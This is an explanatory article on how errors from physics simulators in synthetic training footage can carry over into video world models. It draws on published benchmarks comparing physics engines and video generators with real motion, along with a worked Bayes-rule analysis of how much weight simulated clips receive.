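# How simulator errors in synthetic training video can distort learned world models

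## Simulated footage, world models and how an error could pass between them

A world model is a machine-learning model that predicts what happens next in an environment, often given an action. A video world model predicts video frames. For example, given a second of footage of a robot arm above a cup and the command to close the gripper, it generates the frames that should come next. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how roboticists use these models to produce training data, let an agent practise inside them, test a finished controller without a physical robot, and choose between actions by comparing the predicted results.

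Developers train these models on recorded video, some of which now comes from a simulator rather than a camera. A simulator combines a physics engine, which computes the motion of objects step by step from approximate equations, with scenes, scripted behaviour and a renderer that draws the pictures. Video games contain the same parts. Synthetic video is footage rendered from a simulator or a game, as distinct from generated video, which a generative model makes. Physics engines approximate because exact computation would take too much computing power. Mei and colleagues attribute part of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between behaviour in simulation and in reality, to those approximations.

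A simulator artifact is a regularity in synthetic video that comes from how the simulator was built and does not hold in the real world. An inherited error is a wrong prediction that a world model makes because its simulated training footage showed the same wrong thing. How often artifacts lead to inherited errors, and how those errors affect an agent that learns inside the model, are empirical questions. The answers matter because synthetic footage also improves some models, which gives people good reason to keep using it.

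### How a video world model learns

Researchers use the term "world model" for very different systems, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what such a model should predict or how to build one. The definitions are more settled for video. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes between models that predict the next observation using only earlier observations and models that also take the current action as an input. A model without the action input averages over whatever people, animals or robots tended to do in its training videos, so it is poorly suited to comparing actions. It is still a useful starting point. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), most action-conditioned video models begin as ordinary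 video generators, and developers then add inputs for actions.

In the textbook form of training, the network receives the opening frames of a clip and returns a probability distribution over the next frame. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next frame in the recording. Training adjusts the network's parameters to increase the sum of these scores over all clips. The score measures only how well the network predicts the recording, with no separate check for gravity or friction, so a network trained on game footage is scored against the game's physics.

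Most current video models use a different procedure, called diffusion, to a similar end. A separate network usually compresses the clip into a smaller numerical code. The training program adds random noise to that code, from slight to overwhelming amounts, and the model learns to estimate the noise. Its loss is the squared difference between the true and estimated noise. To produce a new clip, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the earlier frames and perhaps an action. To predict further ahead, the model runs on its own outputs, in what is called a rollout, so an early mistake becomes part of what it uses to predict every later frame.

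A physics engine calculates how a ball falls from its mass and the forces on it. A video world model instead samples one future from the range that followed similar frames in its training data. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *From Generation to Simulation*, a review of 200 works, and attribute to it failures such as collisions that defy physical intuition and objects that vanish without cause. The distinction matters for synthetic video because a model that samples from its data has no independent physical law to check a simulator against.

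### Why developers add synthetic video

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the same Shanghai team, first argues for simulated data on the grounds that some events are hard to film. A robot that must recover when a grasped object slips has to see many slips, and a legged robot that must get up again has to fall. In simulation, an engineer can stage a slip a thousand times, and a fall breaks nothing. The monograph also argues that simulation provides exact labels. The simulator holds the position of every object, the depth of every pixel and the force at every contact, whereas someone who films a real kitchen has to estimate these afterwards or do without them. Internet video is abundant but, as Zhu points out, it also rarely comes with a record of the actions that produced it, and collecting such records on physical machines is expensive.

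For learning about causes, the most important advantage of simulated footage is replay. A developer can save a state, restart from it, and change one thing, such as the friction of the table, the push, or the weight of the box. The two clips then differ only in that cause and its consequences, a comparison that uncontrolled footage almost never offers. Developers can also use domain randomization, varying many settings at once across training runs so that a model does not depend on any one of them. According to *Physical AI*, replay shows how friction works in the simulator, and the result applies to real friction only after somebody has checked the simulator against measurements.

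*PhysAlign* (2026) compares a video generator trained on 3,000 synthetic clips with one trained on a dataset of real footage about ten times as large. The generator trained on synthetic clips scored higher on a physics measure and on VBench, a general benchmark for generated video. The two models also differed in training method, so the higher scores cannot be attributed to the footage alone.

Robot control offers a cleaner comparison. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained policies (rules by which an agent chooses actions) to push a T-shaped block to a target using camera images. With only 10 real demonstrations, a policy succeeded in 2 of 20 real trials. Adding simulated demonstrations raised the best result to 14 of 20. With 50 real demonstrations, adding simulated ones raised the best result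 from 10 of 20 to 19 of 20.

### Four kinds of simulator artifact

Wrong dynamics are an obvious source of error. MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics, lets solid objects overlap slightly to keep computation smooth and fast. This is harmless for many tasks, but *Physical AI* notes that in a tight insertion, a part can slide into place where the real one would jam. Footage of that insertion shows a success that the real parts would not allow. A better friction value or a stiffer contact setting fixes some dynamics errors. Others are structural, meaning that they come from the form of the equations or the solver, and no choice of parameters removes them. For example, a simulator that leaves out the twisting of a cable will get the cable's motion wrong at every setting.

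Appearance errors affect how a scene looks but not how its objects move. In one experiment by Wei and colleagues, the simulated table had no shadows, while the scene standing in for reality did. A shadow helps show whether a block is touching the table or hovering above it. A model trained only on the shadowless version would have no basis for predicting how the shadow moves as the block lifts.

A collection of clips can be misleading even when every clip is correct, because the choice of what to include can be skewed. People who build scenes by hand tend to make few of them and keep them tidy, so the footage often shows bare tabletops and rarely shows clutter. Ending clips too early can also skew the footage. If the simulator resets as soon as an object slips, the footage contains slips but no recoveries, and a model could learn that a recovery never follows a slip. Improving the equations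 of motion does not fix these problems.

Scripted behaviour is the remaining kind. A program usually controls the robot arms, cars and pedestrians in a simulator. Motion planners, which compute a path from exact knowledge of the scene, produce smoother and more direct movements than a human operator would. Some pipelines also discard every failed attempt. A world model trained only on successes tends to predict that the next attempt will succeed too. *Physical AI* describes this as a known weakness of video models that learn from demonstrations, including filmed ones.

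The monograph divides the reality gap slightly differently, into dynamics, observation, distribution, and how the simulator defines success. For footage, behaviour deserves a separate category, because a script can create a false link between two events without breaking any law of motion.

### Predicting frames and getting the causes right

Suppose a driving simulator switches on the windscreen wipers whenever the road is wet. Cars take longer to stop on wet roads, so a model can predict long stopping distances from moving wipers and be right every time on footage from this simulator. If the wipers are switched on when the road is dry, the car should stop as quickly as it does with them off, but a model that relied on the wipers will predict a long stopping distance.

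The error here is in the model's "causal belief", meaning how its predictions change when one cause in the scene changes and the rest stays fixed. The term refers to a pattern of responses that an experimenter can measure by changing the cause and looking at the output, and does not imply that the model has opinions. The definition follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose account of causality *Directed Information* (2026) summarises. Pearl distinguishes the distribution of an outcome Y among cases where X happens to equal x, written P(Y | X = x), from its distribution when someone forces X to that value, written P(Y | do(X = x)). These distributions can differ completely if a third factor causes both X and Y, as rain causes both wiper use and skids.

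Training on recorded frames rewards a model for reproducing the observed relation between actions and outcomes. This is sometimes enough to predict the effects of interventions, for example when the recordings include every relevant action in every relevant situation and no hidden factor influences both action and outcome, but in general it is not. Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that for almost all causal models, observational data alone do not determine the effects of interventions, a result that *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) takes as background. Two models can therefore agree on all recorded video but predict different effects from an intervention, and more video of the same kind would not distinguish them.

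Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, show how large the effect can be. They trained a small video diffusion model on tasks such as kicking a ball through a crosswind and pushing blocks on a table. In the training clips the agent mostly took one default action, and they controlled how often it did something else. They then used the model to choose actions and measured regret, the shortfall from the best available action, on a scale where the best action scores 0 and a random one averages 1. Regret averaged 0.13 when 25% of clips departed from the default and 0.69 when only 0.5% did. The footage differed only in the agent's behaviour, as the physics of each task stayed the same.

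The appearance of the videos did not reveal the problem either. In the simulated block-pushing task, the pixel accuracy of a model's predictions had almost no correlation with the quality of the decisions based on them (about −0.03). A model that produced more realistic video could even lead to worse decisions. The standard model had a Fréchet Video Distance of 22, against 80 for the version Kim and colleagues had corrected for planning (lower means closer to the statistics of the recorded footage), yet its regret was 3.1 times as high.

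Training on a correct simulator does not guarantee that a model learns the right mechanism either. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on planetary orbits computed from Newton's laws. The network predicted orbits accurately, even for solar systems absent from its training data. The researchers then gave it a small number of examples of gravitational force and had it predict the rest. Its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, which changed depending on the slice of data used. Because the test measures how a network extends what it has learned, it does not prove that the original orbit predictions rested on a false law. But it does show that accurate predictions are not enough to establish that a model has learned correct physics. It also complicates the search for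 inherited errors, since a model can be wrong about a cause that its simulator represented correctly.

### How much weight the simulator gets

A simple calculation using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, shows when simulator artifacts should matter most. This result is not an experimental finding about any network.

Let L be the share of training clips that come from a simulator. Let c be a context, meaning everything the model has to go on: the preceding frames and perhaps an action. Write p_sim(c) for the frequency of that context among simulated clips and p_real(c) for its frequency among real ones. Out of all training clips, a fraction L p_sim(c) are simulated and show c, and a fraction (1 − L) p_real(c) are real and show c. So among the clips that show c, the simulated share is

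w(c) = L p_sim(c) / (L p_sim(c) + (1 − L) p_real(c)).

The predictor with the best possible average score under the logarithmic rule is the one that reproduces the mixture in its data. In context c it gives weight w(c) to the simulator's futures and 1 − w(c) to the real ones:

p(next | c) = w(c) p_sim(next | c) + (1 − w(c)) p_real(next | c).

Zhu's general formula for a world model has the same structure. It averages predictions over all the environments the agent might be in, weighting each by its probability given what the agent has seen so far. One possibility about the environment is that the clip comes from a simulator.

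If 2% of a collection of 10 million clips are simulated, it has 200,000 simulated clips and 9.8 million real ones. Suppose the developers wanted more footage of pallets sliding off forklifts, so these scenes make up 1 in 100 simulated clips but only 1 in 100,000 real ones. The collection then has 2,000 simulated clips of sliding pallets and 98 real ones, so w, the simulated share, is 2,000 / 2,098, or about 0.95. If the simulator's friction is too low and its pallets slide too far, about 95% of rollouts sampled from the ideal predictor will follow the simulator's version of the slide. A model that predicted a single average outcome would have an error about 95% as large as the simulator's.

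When a scene is equally common in both sources, w equals L, so with an overall share of 2% the simulator contributes only 2% of the prediction. w rises with the ratio of the scene's frequency in simulated footage to its frequency in real footage. At L = 2%, the two sources contribute equally to the prediction when a scene is 49 times as common in simulated footage as in real footage. If there is no real footage of a scene, w is 1 however small L is. Developers add synthetic video to supply events that cameras rarely catch, so they deliberately raise this ratio where real footage is least able to correct a mistake.

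A high w is useful when the simulator gets the pallet right, because the model then learns a correct prediction that 98 real clips might have been too few to teach. This is the reason for using simulated footage. L is the simulated share of the clips the model sees in training, which can differ from the share on disk. A developer who samples the simulated clips five times as often raises L, and during a final training stage on synthetic video alone, L is 1.

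### When rendered frames look real

So far the context has been only a type of scene, but actual frames also show whether a clip looks rendered. Flat lighting, clean textures and missing camera noise can all reveal a clip's source, and an ideal predictor would use these cues. When it starts from real camera footage, the only simulated clips that would affect its predictions are those that could pass for camera footage.

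The pallet example shows how much this helps. We can assume that every real clip looks real and vary the fraction of the 2,000 simulated pallet clips that also look real.

| Simulated pallet clips that look real | Number of such clips | Real pallet clips | Simulator's weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 98 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10 | 200 | 98 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 2 | 1,000 | 98 | 0.91 |
| All | 2,000 | 98 | 0.95 |

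With a crude renderer, the simulator's wrong friction barely affects predictions about real forklifts, because the model has in effect learned two kinds of physics and uses the look of the picture to select between them. Better rendering removes that cue but leaves the friction wrong. Some tools are designed to make simulated footage look real. Cosmos-Transfer, a model from the chip company NVIDIA, turns a simulator's outlines and depth maps into realistic video, but the motion still comes from the simulator. Other cues may survive, such as a planner's overly smooth arm movements, but a model often has to predict the crucial contact before many of them have appeared.

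Experiments with robot policies support this, though the policies predict actions and not frames. Wei and colleagues used a second simulator in place of reality, which let them remove the visual and physical differences separately. When the simulators' physics differed, making them look identical lowered the success rate somewhat, and labeling each example with its source restored it. When the physics matched, making them look identical raised the success rate. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of policies that had learned from both simulated and real data. Using final-layer activations, the classifiers could tell simulation from reality with 74% to 93% accuracy, so the networks had kept the distinction almost until they output an action.

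The realism of a rendered clip does not indicate whether it is safe to mix into the training data, because photorealism helps only where the engine is accurate and is a hazard elsewhere.

### What the formula leaves out

The ideal predictor treats every context as a separate case and has unlimited data for each. A real network has limited data and uses the same parameters for rendered and filmed scenes, and for pallets and cups, so training on one context may change its predictions in another. An artifact could therefore affect predictions about real footage even where w is close to zero. Shared parameters can also reduce errors. Thousands of real clips of other sliding objects might pull the forklift prediction toward the truth, even though the simulator has a weight of 0.95 in that exact scene.

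Developers depend on this sharing, because a network that kept rendered and real footage entirely apart could learn nothing about the real world from synthetic video. *PhysAlign* explains its gains in terms of this sharing, saying that the generator had already learned a good deal about motion from its earlier training and that the small synthetic set drew out and reinforced that knowledge. No one has shown that the mechanism filters out inaccurate lessons while passing on accurate ones.

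Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, come closest to describing the trade-off. For diffusion policies that learn from two sources, they derive a weight much like w(c), except that it counts examples by how similar their internal representations in the network are, instead of by exact match. Three cases follow. If the representations of simulated and real scenes are far apart, the policy gains nothing from the simulation. If they coincide, the policy cannot distinguish the two sources, and its output varies between the actions suited to each. If they are close but still distinguishable, the policy can use what it learned in simulation and adapt it to real scenes.

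Lei and colleagues ran experiments on real robots and also between two simulators, one of which stood in for reality. In one case of the harmful kind, from the simulator-only experiments, they changed the mass, friction and size of objects while keeping their appearance similar. On two of three tasks, policies did worse under this change than when the appearance differed as well. In most of their settings, closer agreement between the two sets of representations went with higher success, but when only the physics differed, it could go with lower success.

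## Measured errors of physics engines and of video models

How much wrong physics in synthetic video can harm a video model depends on what the model would have predicted without that video. Footage from an engine that is 1% off would still improve a model whose falling objects take twice as long as they should to land. But if a model already passes momentum along a row of balls fairly well, footage from an engine that does this badly can only make it worse. *GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, August 2026) compared three engines and six video models with the same real experiments, and their ranking changed with the kind of motion.

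### One step of a physics engine

Each step of a physics engine often covers only a few milliseconds. The engine starts from the position and velocity of every object and adds up gravity, motor torques and other applied forces. It then finds objects that touch or overlap and solves for the contact forces that keep them apart and the friction between them. From the total force on each object, it calculates the object's acceleration, which it integrates over time to get a new velocity and position. A renderer draws the scene at regular intervals. If the engine takes 240 steps per second, drawing every eighth state produces video at 30 frames per second.

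MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of that engine's documentation, writes the balance of forces as

M v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀ f.

Here v̇ is the acceleration, M the inertia, τ the applied forces, and c the terms for gravity and rotation. The contact forces are f, and Jᵀ converts them into forces on the moving parts. The engine can calculate everything except f and v̇ fairly directly from the current state. Finding f is the hard part, and most of the large measured errors occur in scenes where contact forces matter.

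*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) catalogues errors from other stages of simulation. To save time, engines check for collisions using simplified shapes instead of the detailed ones the renderer draws. A single convex shape around a mug fills in the opening of its handle, so footage could show a finger stopping in mid-air where the handle looks open. Fast renderers often assume an idealised pinhole camera and leave out lens flare and rolling shutter, which skews fast-moving objects in footage from many real cameras.

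### Free fall

A ball falling under gravity is easy to simulate because the force on it is constant and it touches nothing. The remaining error comes from time integration, and we can calculate it exactly for a common method called semi-implicit Euler. In each step of length h, the method first adds gh to the ball's downward speed, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It then moves the ball at the new speed for the whole step.

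A ball that starts at rest has speed gh during the first step, 2gh during the second, and so on. After n steps it has fallen

gh² (1 + 2 + … + n) = ½ g h² n(n + 1).

The true distance after the same time, nh, is ½ g h² n², so the simulated fall is 1 + 1/n times the true distance. The ball falls too far because the method uses the speed at the end of each step, when the ball is fastest. Using the speed at the start would make the fall too short, at 1 − 1/n times the true distance.

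A real ball falls 1.23 metres in half a second. A simulation running at 240 steps a second takes 120 steps in that time, and its ball falls 0.8% too far, or about 1 centimetre. At 30 steps a second, it takes 15 steps and the error is 6.7%, or about 8 centimetres. Halving the step size roughly halves the error, so a developer can make it as small as the available computing power allows.

Even the coarse version accelerates the ball at exactly 9.81 metres per second squared (m/s²). The extra distance is the same as if the ball had been thrown downward at a speed of gh/2, where h is the time step, instead of dropped. At 240 steps per second, that speed is 2 centimetres a second. Footage used to train a video model would therefore show each fall starting slightly too fast and then accelerating correctly.

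### Contacts, bounces and cloth

Two rigid objects exert no force on each other while they are apart. Once they touch, the force takes whatever value stops them from overlapping, and their velocities can change in an instant. Friction adds another abrupt change, because each contact either sticks or slips, and whichever happens at one contact changes the load on the others. According to MuJoCo's documentation, the standard rigid formulation with friction is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. With several simultaneous contacts, it can also have more than one solution.

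Newton's cradle, the desk toy with a row of hanging steel balls, shows where the ambiguity comes from. When one ball hits another, conservation of momentum and energy gives two equations for two unknown speeds, but when one ball hits a row of four, there are five unknown speeds and still only two equations. In a real cradle, the impact travels from ball to ball through the slightly springy metal, which determines the outcome. A physics engine that treats the balls as perfectly rigid leaves this process out, so its method of approximation determines which balls move and how fast.

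*Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) explains how three physics engines approximate contact differently. Drake treats a contact as a stiff spring with damping. MuJoCo softens the rigid-contact problem so that it has a single solution that a computer can find quickly. Bullet keeps the rigid problem and corrects one contact at a time, but it can stop after a fixed number of rounds even if the forces have not settled. MuJoCo's developers do not consider softness a defect, because all real materials deform slightly and perfect rigidity is also an approximation. That argument is more convincing for a rubber foot on a floor than for steel balls.

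Bounces depend heavily on these settings. According to the *Modeling* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation, the default contact behaves like a critically damped spring, which returns to rest without overshooting. An object that lands on it should hardly rebound unless a developer lowers the damping. The spring's time constant, which sets how quickly it responds, should be at least twice the time step, or the simulation can become unstable. At 180 steps a second, the minimum is about 11 milliseconds. A coarse time step therefore forces collisions to be soft, whatever the material.

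Cloth and soft bodies bend and stretch throughout, so an engine divides them into many small pieces and applies a rule for how neighbouring pieces pull on each other. The three engines in GAUGE each use a different rule for cloth, and a measured stiffness does not carry over directly from one to another. In Genesis, the effective stiffness also depends on how fine the mesh is and how many rounds the solver runs. The Genesis cloth model has no input for resistance to shear, the kind of stretch that turns a square into a diamond. This is a structural error, because a developer cannot enter a fabric's shear stiffness even after measuring it.

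### Early comparisons with real motion

*Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (Collins, Howard and Leitner, 2018) compared a real robot arm's movements with the same movements in several simulators, mostly at default settings. The real arm repeated the movements 20 times, tracked by motion capture to within a millimetre. The best engines followed the arm's own motion closely, but the simulators were much less accurate when the arm pushed a plastic cube along a table. The real cube moved 9.75 centimetres and turned by less than one degree. MuJoCo and one version of Bullet moved it 11.4 and 8.7 centimetres but also tipped it over by 90 degrees, which never happened in reality. The engines that kept it upright moved it less than 1.4 centimetres, in one case because the gripper passed over the cube without touching it. Some of the error in the cube's motion came from errors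 in the arm's position rather than the simulated contact.

Even with the same engine, Bullet, accumulated error was about three times as large in one simulator as in another, possibly because the two used different time steps. Settings also matter in navigation. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which replacing the default rule that lets a robot slide along walls raised the correlation between simulated and real scores from 0.60 to 0.88.

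Acosta and colleagues searched for the friction, stiffness and damping values that made each engine best match 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. After tuning, the average position error was 13.5% of the cube's width in Drake, 14.9% in Bullet and 25.1% in MuJoCo, and orientation was off by 16 to 22 degrees. The real cube barely bounced, and the engines reproduced these dull impacts well. But they mostly failed to reproduce the small bounces, so a simulated cube sometimes slid where the real one hopped, and the two landed on different faces.

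Tuning can hide a wrong model. The measured friction coefficient was 0.18, but the best match came at 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet. Each engine needed a false friction value to make up for some other error. In MuJoCo, no change to the tuned settings improved the average result over all tosses. The researchers found a similar limit when they simulated a two-legged robot landing from a jump. Drake and MuJoCo captured the overall motion well, but in some landings the simulated robot twisted too sharply. Both engines apply contact forces at points, which cannot resist twisting the way the flat of a real foot can.

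### Three engines at default settings

GAUGE covers many more materials and kinds of motion, with 22 task families involving rigid objects, rope, cloth and foam, and about 1,560 motion-capture trials. The researchers measured properties such as mass, friction and stiffness separately. They rebuilt 14 of the tasks in Isaac Sim (NVIDIA's robotics simulator), Genesis and Newton, a newer engine that uses MuJoCo's solver for rigid objects. They entered the measured properties and left all other settings at their defaults.

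Real trials also differ from one another, so the researchers scored each engine against that variation. For each task, they averaged 20 real trials into one trajectory and calculated how far a typical trial strays from it. They then divided the engine's distance from the average by the typical trial's distance. A score of 1 means the engine is as far from the average as a typical real trial. Scores below 1 are about as good as the experiment can detect.

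On a metal cube sliding down a slope, Genesis scored 0.58 and Isaac Sim 0.61, where lower is better. On a metal cube riding a turntable, Isaac Sim scored 0.17 and Genesis 0.57. These scores are for selected variants. The full slope results, which cover three materials and three slope settings, are nearly as good, with neither engine scoring worse than 2.62. The turntable results varied more, with Isaac Sim's scores ranging from 0.17 to 5.70.

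Newton did worse in this group, scoring 20 on the same turntable task and 6 to 25 on the slope setting where the real trials differed least. Acosta and colleagues mention that heavily softened contacts in MuJoCo can let objects creep when friction should hold them. Such creep may explain Newton's scores.

The simulated motion of the bouncing ball was far outside the range of real trials in every engine, with scores of 15.6 for Isaac Sim, 22.5 for Genesis and 22.7 for Newton. A second measure allows for simulated motion that runs early or late. On that measure, Isaac Sim's score fell to 5.6 and the other two fell to near 15, which indicates that much of Isaac Sim's error was in the timing.

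In the real Newton's cradle, the last ball left with 93% of the momentum that the first ball brought in. It left with about 19% in Isaac Sim and 24% in the Newton engine (0.20 and 0.26 of the real value), and Genesis did not produce a usable run. If all five balls stuck together, the last would carry 20%, so the simulated balls behaved much as if they were stuck together. The real balls also hung still for up to 0.38 seconds between impacts, whereas the simulated ones never came to rest.

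The solver may not be the only cause of the shortfall. The text prompts in the same benchmark list the balls' coefficient of restitution as 0.20. This coefficient is the ratio of two objects' separation speed after a collision to their approach speed before it. If the impact passes through four successive collisions, each transfers (1 + e)/2 of the speed, where e is the coefficient. A value of 0.20 would leave the last ball with only 13% of the momentum, and the measured 93% requires a value of about 0.96. If the researchers entered 0.20 into the engines, much of the shortfall comes from a wrong input. The rendered footage would be wrong in either case, but a wrong input is much easier to fix than a solver.

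Cloth and foam produced some of the largest errors. When a motion flung satin through the air, the error scores were 8.5 for Genesis, 9.3 for Newton and 128 for Isaac Sim. On soft foam, even the best engine for each test scored between 10 and 15.

In these tests, the same error gets a better score when the real trials vary more. Isaac Sim scored 0.73 for stretching satin and 7.43 for stretching rayon, even though its error before normalization was almost the same for both, because the real satin trials varied about nine times as much. The tests also cover a limited set of materials and no fluids. They use default settings, which an expert could probably improve on by tuning each scene, so the results apply to footage rendered without such tuning.

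### The same experiments in video models

Wang, Feng and colleagues tested the video models on five of the rigid-object tasks. The models were Alibaba's Wan-2.2 and Wan-2.7, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, Google DeepMind's Genie 3, and two versions of NVIDIA's Cosmos3. Each model received a picture of the scene just before the motion and a text description that included masses and friction values. Software tracked the moving object through the generated video and used an object of known size to convert pixels to metres. When an object accelerates steadily from rest, its distance plotted against the square of time is a straight line whose slope gives the acceleration.

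No model came close to real gravity. Seedance 2.0 was the nearest, at 1.84 m/s² against 9.81 m/s². The others were at 0.45 m/s² or below, and Genie 3 had a slightly negative value, so its ball tended to drift upward. A real ball takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre. At 1.84 m/s² it takes 1.04 seconds, and at 0.45 m/s² it takes 2.1 seconds. The video with the straightest line, from the larger Cosmos3 model, had an acceleration of 0.088 m/s², so a fall can have the right mathematical form even when its acceleration is about a hundred times too small.

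In the sliding-cube test, real wood, plastic and metal cubes accelerated down the slope at nearly the same rate, between 2.57 and 2.67 m/s². In videos from the smaller Cosmos3 model, the wood cube accelerated at 2.06 m/s², which is fairly close, but the plastic cube at only 0.58 and the metal cube at 0.36. The model wrongly made acceleration depend strongly on the material.

The real pendulum had a period of 1.06 seconds. The closest model, Wan-2.7, produced 1.83 seconds, and the other models' periods ranged up to 17.95 seconds. Some of the slowest-looking motion could be slow-motion footage, which is common on the internet, but that would stretch every duration by the same factor, and no single factor fits the results. Wan-2.7's videos would have to run almost eight times too slowly to explain its weak gravity, while its pendulum ran only 1.7 times too slowly.

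Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) tested the slow-motion explanation in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*. They gave six models rendered pictures of balls at heights between 0.5 and 4 metres and measured how long the balls took to land. The models' average effective gravity ranged from 1.51 to 2.27 m/s². Speeding up all of a model's videos by the same factor brought its average near or above 9.81 m/s², but values for individual clips still ranged from about 1.3 to more than 300 m/s². Stating the drop height and ball size in the prompt did not help.

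They also had each model drop two identical balls at the same moment from different heights. The fall times t₁ and t₂ should satisfy

t₁² / t₂² = h₁ / h₂,

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights. Gravity, the scale of the picture and the frame rate all cancel out, so no choice of playback speed can excuse a failure. Most models failed. In videos from Google's Veo 3, the higher ball took on average 6.7 frames longer than the lower one to cover the same distance, and in those from the smaller Wan model it took 4.2 frames less. The two balls were in effect falling under different gravity in the same picture.

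This second study makes the central finding of weak gravity more secure, because GAUGE's evidence is narrower. GAUGE tracks the centre of each object in a flat image, so it misses motion toward or away from the camera, and it leaves cloth and foam out of the video comparison for that reason. It also used only one starting picture per task, and small changes to the prompt had erratic effects. Adding a list of physical errors to avoid made the larger Cosmos3 model's falling ball follow a much straighter line, but made the motion of its sliding wooden cube far worse. The exact ranking of the models is therefore unreliable, but the gap between all of them and real gravity is much larger than these problems could plausibly explain.

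### Where simulated footage could correct a video model

The engines and the video models share three measurements that allow a rough comparison.

| Measurement | Real value | Engines | Video models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-fall acceleration | 9.81 m/s² | 9.81 m/s² as an input, with distance about 1% too long over half a second | −0.05 to 1.84 m/s² |
| Pendulum period | 1.14 s for engines, 1.06 s for video | Newton 1.24 s, Isaac Sim 1.25 s, Genesis 2.82 s | 1.83 to 17.95 s |
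| Momentum passed on in Newton's cradle | 93% | Isaac Sim 19%, Newton 24%, Genesis no usable run | 24% to 76% in four cases, no usable video in six |

The engine entry for free fall comes from the integration formula at 180 steps a second, because the benchmark did not measure the engines' falls separately from their bounces. The two real pendulum periods differ because the researchers estimated them by different methods.

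In free fall, the engine's error is much smaller than any video model's. Training on simulated falls should therefore be able to correct how a video model depicts gravity, and researchers have tried this through fine-tuning. The footage would be safest if each clip ended before the ball hit the ground, since engines get the bounce badly wrong. The pendulum results also support training on footage from Isaac Sim and Newton, but not from Genesis, whose pendulum period is less accurate than that of the best video models.

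The order is reversed for the cradle. In the one setting where Wan-2.2 produced a usable video, the cradle passed on 76% of the momentum, about three times the share in the better engine. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the engine score counts only the first impact, while the video score also averages in later ones, when a cradle has usually lost some of its swing. But the video average excludes six of the ten combinations of model and prompt, which failed to produce a cradle that the researchers could score. Still, training a model like Wan-2.2 on cradle footage from these default runs would push it away from the real result.

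Simulated reference videos could also hide such an error. *RigidBench* (2026) gives a video model the first frame of a simulated clip and scores how closely its continuation follows the simulator's. Its tasks include free flight and a rolling object that strikes a row of three others. According to the benchmark's description, its trajectory scores measure agreement with the simulation, not physical plausibility in general. If the simulator passes too little momentum along the row, a video model that has learned the same error will score better than one that gets the collision right.

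## Learning gravity from simulated falls

Free fall should be the best case for simulated training video, because physics engines compute it to within about 1% and video models get it badly wrong. In *PISA Experiments*, Li, Michel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a video generator on simulated falls and tested it on real ones. Its videos of real objects became much more accurate. The results also depended on how far from the camera the researchers had placed objects, which has nothing to do with the engine's equations.

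### Five thousand simulated drops

The model is given a single picture of an object hanging in mid-air and must generate a video of the object dropping and hitting the floor or whatever is lying there. To film real examples, about 15 volunteers hung household objects from thin wire and recorded the release in slow motion with a phone on a tripod. Each of the 361 clips begins at the moment of release, so the object always starts at rest.

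The training clips came from Kubric, a program that simulates motion with the Bullet physics engine and renders images with Blender. In each clip, one to six scanned household objects fall from a height of 0.5 to 1.5 metres, often onto a pile of other objects. The camera is 0.4 to 0.6 metres above the floor and 1 to 3 metres from the objects. The researchers chose these camera heights and distances to match their real footage.

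The researchers fine-tuned Open-Sora 1.2, an openly available video generator whose objects mostly hung motionless when they should have fallen. Training on 5,000 clips was enough, and sets of up to 20,000 brought no further gain. The model's earlier training on ordinary video was essential. When the researchers reset its main network to random values and trained it on the same 5,000 clips, it did not reach comparable accuracy.

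To score a video, software locates the centre of the falling object in each frame and measures its distance from the object's centre in the matching frame of the recorded clip. The trajectory error is the average of these distances, measured within the image rather than in metres. In a second stage of training, the model generated videos of the simulated scenes and received a reward for matching the recorded clip. The reward in the table below compares optical flow, the movement of pixels from frame to frame.

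| Test clips | Open-Sora | After fine-tuning | After the optical-flow reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 361 real clips | 0.175 | 0.076 | 0.067 |
| 30 simulated clips, familiar objects and backgrounds | 0.139 | 0.036 | 0.026 |
| 30 simulated clips, new objects and backgrounds | 0.130 | 0.028 | 0.022 |

After fine-tuning, Open-Sora also outperformed every commercial model in the comparison on the real clips, including OpenAI's Sora (0.174) and Runway's Gen-3 (0.187). Those models date from 2024, so the ranking is out of date.

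### The difference between real and simulated scores

Fine-tuning reduced Open-Sora's error by 78% on simulated clips with new objects, but by only 57% on real clips. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the sim-to-real gap. The scores support this only in part, because Open-Sora's error was already 0.045 higher on real clips than on simulated ones before fine-tuning, and was 0.048 higher afterwards. Sora, which the researchers did not fine-tune, also had a higher error on real clips (0.174 against 0.140).

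One likely reason is that the real objects moved further across the picture. If a generated object never moves, its error depends entirely on how far the recorded one travels, and most of Open-Sora's objects barely moved. Dividing each final error by its starting value roughly corrects for this. By that measure, 43% of the error remained on real clips and 22% on simulated ones, so the model probably did lose some accuracy going from simulated to real video.

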